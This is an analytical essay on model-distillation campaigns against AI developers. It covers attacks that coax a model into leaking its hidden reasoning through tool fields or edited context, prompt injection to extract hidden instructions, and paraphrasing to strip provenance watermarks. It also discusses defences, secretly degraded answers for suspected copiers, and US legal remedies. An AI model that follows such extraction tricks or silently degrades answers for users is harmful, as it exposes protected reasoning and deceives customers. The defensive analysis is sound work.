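OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation of this kind that began in the first week of July 2026. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model to get at its protected reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. Someone trying to copy the model from Larkfield's supplier might give it a tool for looking up orders, with a field for notes, and persuade it to write its private reasoning there.

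*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI now blocks that route. Before the model sends anything to a tool, a classifier scans it for leaked reasoning. OpenAI also ties each piece of reasoning to the messages that came before it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API drops all the reasoning that followed, so the customer can't change the context and then ask the model to explain its earlier reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

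At a success rate of 0.2%, a copier needs about 500 attempts for each success. He might be able to make that many, but 499 failed attempts to extract reasoning are strong evidence against an account. The filter and the search for suspicious accounts therefore work better together. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the company's approach as layers of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. The 0.2% applies only to the attacks that OpenAI included in its test, and a copier who invents a new one may do much better until OpenAI discovers it.

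It is less clear how much a copier loses without the exact reasoning trace. O’Shei reports that OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks, using either exact traces or high-level summaries. The students trained on exact traces did better, even after a little reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues, by contrast, found that data easily collected from current APIs improved a student's reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defence probably fails if it leaks enough for a copier to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

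These findings are compatible if the copier processes the data before training on it. A summary such as "compare the invoice with the price list, then correct for the discount" has little detail for a model to learn from, but another model can expand it into a full solution, and the copier can keep the expansion if it arrives at the right answer. The two teams also used different tasks, and reconstructing a solution should be easier in mathematics than in a long security investigation with many false starts. If so, hiding exact traces protects some skills much better than others. To prevent reconstruction completely, the developer would also have to withhold summaries and worked solutions, which many customers pay for.

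Hiding a model's reasoning already causes problems for honest customers. O'Shei points out that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to find out what a long automated process is doing. Reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, but faults often show up there first. If Larkfield's assistant decides that every scratched table deserves a full refund, an engineer who can read its reasoning may notice after three refunds. Without it, she may not find out until the accounts department spots the problem.

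### Anthropic's October measures

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported much better results from its own defences. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from "early evidence" that new methods have reduced the data that copiers harvest by about 90 to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, gives Anthropic's more precise claim that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

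The figure therefore covers only hidden reasoning. Copiers don't need reasoning tokens to collect finished programs, have Claude clean their data or have it grade a student model's attempts, so all of that could continue without affecting the figure. The range is also wide. If copiers used to extract a billion tokens a week, they would now get between 10 million and 100 million, and 100 million could still be a useful training set.

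Anthropic made the estimate itself and can count only the extraction it recognises. If some copiers moved to accounts that Anthropic has not yet linked to them, the count would fall even if the copying continued. This is plausible, because Alibaba moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. But Anthropic can see the text its models return, so it should be able to find leaked reasoning even in accounts it doesn't suspect. The estimate is good evidence that the known methods of extraction have become much less productive.

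The Chinese news item *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) adds that the measures make it harder to probe Claude's reasoning repeatedly through proxy networks, and that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. Anthropic considers the system roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to make biological weapons. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because the two systems face different opponents, and a copier can learn from each failure and try again with a company's engineers and budget.

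Copiers have also had little time to adapt to the measures. The reported drop doesn't show what happens if they stop pursuing the hidden text and reconstruct it from visible answers, as Javaheri and colleagues did in a paper that appeared two weeks before Anthropic's report. A copier who switched to that method would extract almost no reasoning tokens, so the switch would look like a success for the measures in Anthropic's count.

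The false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that the system can still block legitimate requests, and that Anthropic may charge for them even though the customer gets no answer. If the rate applies to each request and each conversation counts as one request, Larkfield, with its 500 conversations a day, would lose at most one every two days and be charged 2 cents for it. A bigger customer that runs 10 million automated requests a day could lose up to 10,000, and a program in the middle of a long task may have to start again. The rate is also an average, and it can differ between customers. Larkfield's simple complaints may never set off the classifier, while a company that has the model explain its steps for auditors may set it off every day.

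### Secretly worse answers for suspected copiers

A copier whose request is blocked learns that the developer has noticed him, and he can move to another account. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore advise developers to alter their responses subtly when they suspect malicious distillation, so that copying is less useful. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that this advice applies when the developer is highly confident that a request is malicious, and that the developer would not tell the user about the change.

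Secretly giving a copier spoiled answers could waste more of their time than closing their accounts on the first day. They might train on those answers for two months and find out only when their model performs poorly. They would also have to doubt every answer they had already collected.

But copiers are better able than most customers to notice the change. According to the same advisory, Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one. Copiers can run the programs they receive, compare mathematical answers with known solutions and send the same question through two accounts. Larkfield does none of this, so it would approve the wrong refund. Altered answers are most likely to pass a copier's checks when they are hard to verify, as legal or medical explanations are, but honest customers would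 find those hard to verify too.

The harm to honest customers depends on how sure the developer is that an account is copying. With the detector described earlier, which is right 9% of the time, ten of every eleven altered answers would go to honest customers. With strong evidence from a whole group of accounts, that share could be very small. Even then, an account used for copying may also serve innocent people. Resellers mix copiers' requests with those of programmers who only want a working program, and Moonshot's customers believed they were asking Kimi. If someone steals Larkfield's API key and uses it to copy the model, the developer may start sending bad answers to Larkfield's customers. A company can complain the same day if its account is closed, but it won't know to complain if its answers get slightly worse.

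Developers already differ in how openly they intervene. In June 2026, three months before the agencies recommended subtle measures against distillation, Anthropic announced that users can see when it intervenes against a distillation attempt. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would become less effective, without telling the user, for people who use it to develop competing models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison, a software developer and blogger, believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this sort.

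Visible measures are usually the better choice. A developer sure enough to spoil an account's answers is usually sure enough to close the account. If it wants to keep watching a suspect instead, it can return short, correct answers without worked steps. These are less useful for training, and they do far less damage than deliberate errors if the suspect turns out to be Larkfield. Deliberate errors would be defensible only for an account with no honest users, which is hard to establish because the account may belong to a reseller.

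### Provenance signals

If these defences fail, the developer may still want to show that a rival trained a model on its answers. It can hide a provenance signal in the answers, a statistical mark that a student model should pick up during training. In a common version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the developer's model chooses words from the first half slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but a student that imitates the answers may acquire the same preference.

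To test a suspect model, the developer has it write some text and counts the words from the first half. Without the mark, about 500 of every 1,000 words should come from that half. If 560 do, the probability of a count that high by chance is roughly one in 12,000. Detecting a weaker preference takes more text. A share of 51% could easily be chance in a sample of 1,000 words, but would be practically impossible by chance in a sample of 100,000. The test is easy to run when a rival has released its model for download, because anyone can then generate as much text as it requires.

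Liu and colleagues tested three such methods: ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity. The marks barely reduced the students' accuracy or resemblance to the teacher, which suggests that the altered answers were still good. However, the marks often did not carry over to the students. ADFP's test frequently found no signal. GINSEW separated marked from unmarked students most clearly when the copier used QEDKS. With Radioactivity, the evidence was sometimes weaker in students trained on marked answers than in those trained on unmarked ones. A thousand short training examples may be too few to teach a student a slight preference, so copying through millions of exchanges could leave a clearer mark. Nobody has published such a test on a commercial model.

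A copier who suspects a mark can rewrite the answers before training on them. The benchmark tested two rewriting methods, a paraphrasing program called DIPPER and back-translation (translating the text into French and back into English). The table shows the accuracy of students trained by plain imitation, with fidelity (similarity to the teacher's answers) in brackets. A student trained on unmarked answers scored 58.3% (0.374).

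| Training text | ADFP | GINSEW | Radioactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked answers | 60.3% (0.325) | 56.3% (0.376) | 58.1% (0.377) |
| Marked answers, paraphrased | 56.7% (0.140) | 56.2% (0.167) | 56.1% (0.173) |
| Marked answers, back-translated | 48.9% (0.035) | 51.1% (0.047) | 48.6% (0.088) |

Back-translation lowered accuracy to about 49 to 51%, a large loss to accept for removing a mark. Paraphrasing lowered it by only 0.1 to 3.6 points. Paraphrasing also made the student much less similar to the teacher, but a rival who wants a capable model has no reason to mind that and may even prefer it. These figures also depend on the programs used. A good language model could probably rewrite an answer without damaging its formulas and code, and companies accused of copying have such models.

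The experiment provides less evidence on whether rewriting defeats the marks, because rewriting can't remove a signal that the student never acquired. With plain imitation, ADFP left no signal, and GINSEW's score was no higher for marked answers than for unmarked ones. Only Radioactivity left a signal, which both kinds of rewriting weakened. Back-translation brought the score closer to that of an unmarked student.

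Finding a mark would also not show how it got there. Customers publish a model's answers on websites, and a company that trains on web pages may pick up the mark without opening an account. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors. Someone could also fake a mark. Liu and colleagues cite *DITTO*, a 2026 paper on a spoofing attack that uses distillation to imitate another model's watermark.

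### Tests of a model's origin

A developer that hid nothing in its model's answers can still compare a suspect model with its own. Liu and colleagues tested one such method, DuFFin, which gives both models the same questions and measures how often they agree. It also gives the questions to unrelated models, because two good models will agree on many questions simply because both are right. The most informative questions are those on which models usually differ, such as those that the developer's model gets wrong in an unusual way.

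DuFFin recognised students that had learned through QEDKS, but it did not reliably score students trained by plain imitation or SODA higher than unrelated models. As with antidistillation sampling, this may be partly because plain imitation had transferred so little, leaving hardly any of the teacher's behaviour to detect. If so, the failure is less worrying, because the copies that matter commercially are those that did learn something.

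The questions also have to cover the subjects on which the copier collected answers. If he collected only programming answers, a test on history and geography won't detect the copying, and the developer may not know which subject to test. Liu and colleagues recommend a broader set of questions about behaviour that persists through different kinds of training. Until such a set exists, the developer can't rule out copying because of a low score, and needs account records to support a high one before safely accusing anyone.

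## What the law lets a developer do about copying

A developer that has traced copied answers to a particular company can close the accounts without going to court. To recover money or stop the company from using the answers, it needs a law that covers the copying. Most of the laws it could use are older than language models. American law matters most because the developers that have reported large copying campaigns are American.

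### Contract

Anyone who opens an account with OpenAI or Anthropic accepts terms that forbid using the answers from its models to build competing models. To win a claim for breach, the developer must show that the defendant agreed to the terms and broke them, and that the breach caused a loss a court can calculate.

A developer's terms are harder to enforce when the company training the model buys access through a reseller. The reseller accepted the terms, probably under a false name, and its customer may never have seen them. The developer can argue that the reseller acted for the customer, or that the customer induced the breach, but the records that could prove either are usually abroad. A company that buys recorded conversations from data vendors, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, hasn't agreed to the developer's terms at all.

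The developer's loss is also hard to prove. A copier who paid the list price has already paid all that the developer charges for the answers, and a court can't easily estimate how much business the developer lost to a rival's model when nobody knows how much the answers improved that model.

A developer that wins a lawsuit against a Chinese company may still struggle to collect damages, because Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments. Much depends on what the defendant owns outside China. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, is easier to collect from than a reseller that rents servers in Hong Kong. In practice, terms of service are most useful as grounds for closing accounts.

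### Copyright

Copyright binds even people who never agreed to a developer's terms of use, so it would protect developers better than those terms if they owned the copyright in their models' answers, but they usually don't. The US Copyright Office took the position in a January 2025 report that copyright protects only what a human author contributed, and that writing a prompt, even a detailed one, does not by itself give a person enough control over the result to count as its author. So if Claude writes a program in reply to a one-line request, nobody owns the copyright in that program.

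Courts may disagree with the Copyright Office, though a federal appeals court also required a human author two months later. Even if they did, it would help developers little, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms assign any rights in the answers to the customer. Copyright also protects wording, not methods. If a student model learns from its teacher how to check a refund claim but doesn't repeat the teacher's sentences, copyright doesn't cover what it learned.

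Larkfield has a somewhat better claim to its assistant's instructions, because its employees wrote them. A competitor who pastes the whole page into another assistant is copying a human work. But the law gives short practical directions little protection, and the competitor could reword the rules.

### Trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out. To win a claim, the owner must also show that somebody obtained, used or disclosed the secret improperly. Improper means include theft and misrepresentation but not reverse engineering, which is figuring out how a product works by examining it.

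A model's weights easily meet this definition, but a single answer doesn't, because the developer sells answers to anyone who qualifies for an account and lets customers publish them. Whether a very large collection of answers can be secret when each one isn't remains an open question, though *Compulife v. Newman* gives some support to developers who argue that it can.

Compulife let visitors to its website look up life-insurance quotes from a database it kept secret. Competitors hired a hacker, whose program requested every possible quote for two postal areas, more than 43 million in all. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that using a program to take so many quotes could be an improper way to obtain the database's contents, even though anyone could look up a single quote. In 2024 the court upheld a judgment for Compulife on its trade-secret claim.

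The comparison with a language model is imperfect. Each quote was an entry in Compulife's database, so enough quotes reproduced a large part of it. Claude's answers are not pieces of its weights, and a student model trained on them has different weights. Compulife also expected people to look up a few prices by hand, whereas AI developers sell API access so that programs can send requests in bulk. Automation alone is therefore weak evidence against a copier. A false identity is better evidence, because the statute names misrepresentation. The developer's best claim probably concerns hidden reasoning, because it withholds that reasoning from all its customers and a copier has to use deceptive prompts to extract it.

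*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in Massachusetts in February 2025, raised a similar question. OpenEvidence, which makes an assistant that answers doctors' medical questions, accused a competitor of using a health professional's identity to gain access and prompt injection to extract the assistant's hidden instructions. The court did not rule on whether tricking a model is an improper means. A defendant could point out that OWASP tells companies to assume outsiders can discover these instructions, which makes it harder to call them secret.

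### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and held that he had not broken this law because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for using it did not matter.

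Someone who uses Larkfield's stolen API key has no authorization to access the system. A customer who opens an account in his own name, pays, and then trains a model on the answers had authorized access, so he has broken a contract but probably not this law.

It is harder to judge whether using fake accounts is illegal. A copier who lies about his identity evades Anthropic's ban on Chinese companies, but Anthropic's own system still gives him the account. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials may violate the act and may also be wire fraud, and that related payments could be money laundering. Paying the full price might not excuse the copier. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who uses important lies to get a deal can commit fraud even if he didn't intend to cause a financial loss. But only the government can prosecute wire fraud, and China has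 no extradition treaty with the United States.

No American developer is known to have sued one of the accused Chinese companies for distillation. One reason may be that damages would be hard to collect. Another may be that a defendant could demand the developer's internal records, including those on how it gathered its own training data. The closest lawsuit so far is Microsoft's against the Storm-2139 network, which resold stolen access to AI services. The use of stolen keys made that case comparatively easy, but the named defendants still lived in four countries.

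### The White House memorandum and the bills in Congress

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks the computer-misuse and trade-secret acts are probably too weak against large-scale copying linked to a state. Officials and lawmakers have proposed penalties that wouldn't require a developer to win a lawsuit.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The memorandum is about proxy accounts and prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) instead described those copying the models as "cracking into" American networks, which would be a simple case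 under the computer-misuse act.

The memorandum promises to tell American companies who is copying their models and how, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. It also promises to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it imposes no penalty. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the State Department told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

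Two bills would penalize copiers. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or H.R. 8283. Senators Hagerty and Kim, with two colleagues, introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or the BLADE Act. Each would have the government identify copiers within 180 days and publish a list. The table describes both bills as introduced, but a House committee later amended H.R. 8283.

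| | House bill (H.R. 8283) | Senate bill (S. 5252) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 15 April 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Department that identifies copiers | State | Commerce |
| Export restrictions | A committee of officials votes on each copier | Required for every copier |
| Freezing of property | The President may order it | The President must order it or sign a waiver |
| Copying before the first assessment | Does not trigger the vote on export restrictions | Counts |
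| Latest recorded step | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it | Referral to the Senate Banking Committee |

The committee vote on the House bill was 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, says the Senate bill would "authorize" sanctions, but the bill's text says the President "shall" impose them. Just Security prefers the House bill's "may". An offer to spare Alibaba from sanctions if it stopped copying models would give it a reason to stop, but a President who has to impose sanctions can't make that offer. The Senate bill's waiver gives the President back some of this freedom, though the President has to certify to Congress that each waiver is in the national interest.

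Both bills would restrict exports through the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not send controlled goods without a licence. CNAS points out that the Commerce Department doesn't count a model's answers delivered through an API as controlled goods. A listed company might therefore still be able to buy them legally. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would close this gap, but that would do little against copiers who already use false names. Losing chips and software, and facing more cautious banks and suppliers, would hurt a listed company more than losing access to the model's answers.

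Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. On 15 October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that the government had not put any Chinese model company on the Entity List over distillation. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill and the government to put the companies on the list.

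Measures outside these bills may have had more effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a new flagship model. One unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. This would be rare evidence that copied answers mattered to a Chinese company's schedule, but it rests on one person's word. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November also limits Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in foreign data centres, whether or not they have copied anything. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become a year or more if it loses that access completely.

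### Sharing information among competitors

A copier who spreads his requests over several companies is easier to catch if those companies share information. Antitrust law discourages this, because competitors that exchange information about customers and then refuse the same ones can look like a cartel. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share some information through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But uncertainty about the antitrust rules limited this sharing, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg report cited by Just Security.

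According to Just Security, narrow sharing of security information would probably survive an antitrust challenge in court, where a judge would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. But companies' lawyers have to do that analysis for each exchange, which is too slow when a reseller replaces its accounts within hours. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission solved a similar problem in 2014 by stating that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks should not raise antitrust concerns. Congress passed an exemption the next year, but it may not cover distillation, because a copier uses no malware and doesn't break into a network.

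Privacy law adds a second difficulty, because the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers and their messages. The Act has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but CNAS says it is unsettled whether the exception covers sharing across a whole industry. CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes, which are short codes that are calculated from prompts but don't reveal their text. If OpenAI and Google both find the same code, they have probably received the same prompt. An ordinary hash changes completely when the copier changes one word, so the companies would need a kind that produces similar codes for similar texts.

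CNAS also wants the forum to include xAI, which was not a member in June, and routing services such as OpenRouter. Wider sharing would make mistakes more harmful. If a thief uses Larkfield's key to copy a model and one developer reports the account, Larkfield could lose access to every leading model at once. Any exemption should therefore come with a quick way to appeal.

### The objection about training data

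Many people find it hard to sympathise with the developers, who trained their own models on books, articles and pictures without asking permission. American AI companies still face several lawsuits over this (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such lawsuit, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

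Anthropic's defenders can reply that the settlement concerned how the company got the books. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that this did not excuse downloading and keeping pirated copies. The same distinction weakens the accused Chinese companies' position, because using fake accounts and stolen cards is also a wrongful way to get material. But it weakens the developers' case too. If training on someone else's properly obtained text is lawful, it is hard to see why training on properly purchased answers should count as theft. The book authors had a stronger claim than the developers, because they own the copyright in their books and the developers usually own none in the answers.

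Another reply is that a student model competes directly with its teacher, while a chatbot rarely replaces a novel. The difference is real for novels but smaller for news and reference works, where a chatbot's answer can save the reader a visit to the publisher's site. The objection is therefore strongest against laws that would punish the training itself. It is no defence to fraud, since a company that paid for pirating books can still be defrauded by someone using stolen credit cards.

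### How far a ban would reach

Both bills define a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The copier must also do at least one of three things: get around an access control, identity check or regional restriction; use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials; or violate terms that specifically forbid training on the model's answers. Training that the owner permits is not an attack, so the same distillation technique can be legitimate or forbidden depending on the owner's permission.

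The first two conditions describe the fake accounts in Anthropic's reports fairly well. The third lets a private company decide, through its terms of service, what the government will punish. The Center for Data Innovation criticises the House bill for relying so heavily on such terms. A newspaper whose terms forbid training on its articles would get no comparable help.

The bills name only China and Russia, but both cover any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack of any size. Suppose a graduate student in Toronto pays for 1,000 answers from Claude under her own name and, against Anthropic's terms, trains a small model on them to test whether a defence works. If the government identified her, the Senate bill would require it to freeze any property she has in the United States unless the President signed a waiver. An American company that collected a million answers in the same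 way would not be covered. Officials are unlikely to pursue the student, but her university's lawyers may still tell her not to run the experiment.

Much public knowledge about copying comes from experiments like Stanford's Alpaca, whose makers barred commercial use partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited competing models. Open-model developers also use distillation routinely, as the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3. They can stay within the rules by choosing teacher models whose owners allow it, and according to CNAS, OpenRouter has a setting that sends requests only to such models. Sanctions could also affect people who never queried an American model. Just Security warns that freezing a Chinese developer's property would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on its free models.

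The bills let officials infer a copier's purpose from the number and pattern of requests, the use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. These signs are reasonable grounds for opening an investigation but weak grounds for a sanction, because they can have innocent explanations.

A third proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026, is more cautious. Johnson reports that it would have the standards agency NIST define a distillation attack, distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers, and write voluntary guidance. It carries no penalties, so it would deter nobody by itself. CNAS limits its own definition to copying "at scale" for a foreign adversary, to leave out minor violations. Congress could borrow that threshold, or it could delete the condition about terms of service and remove the word "contractual" from the condition about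 access controls. With either change, the law would still cover the fake accounts and stolen credentials, but the student in Toronto would settle any dispute with Anthropic under her contract.
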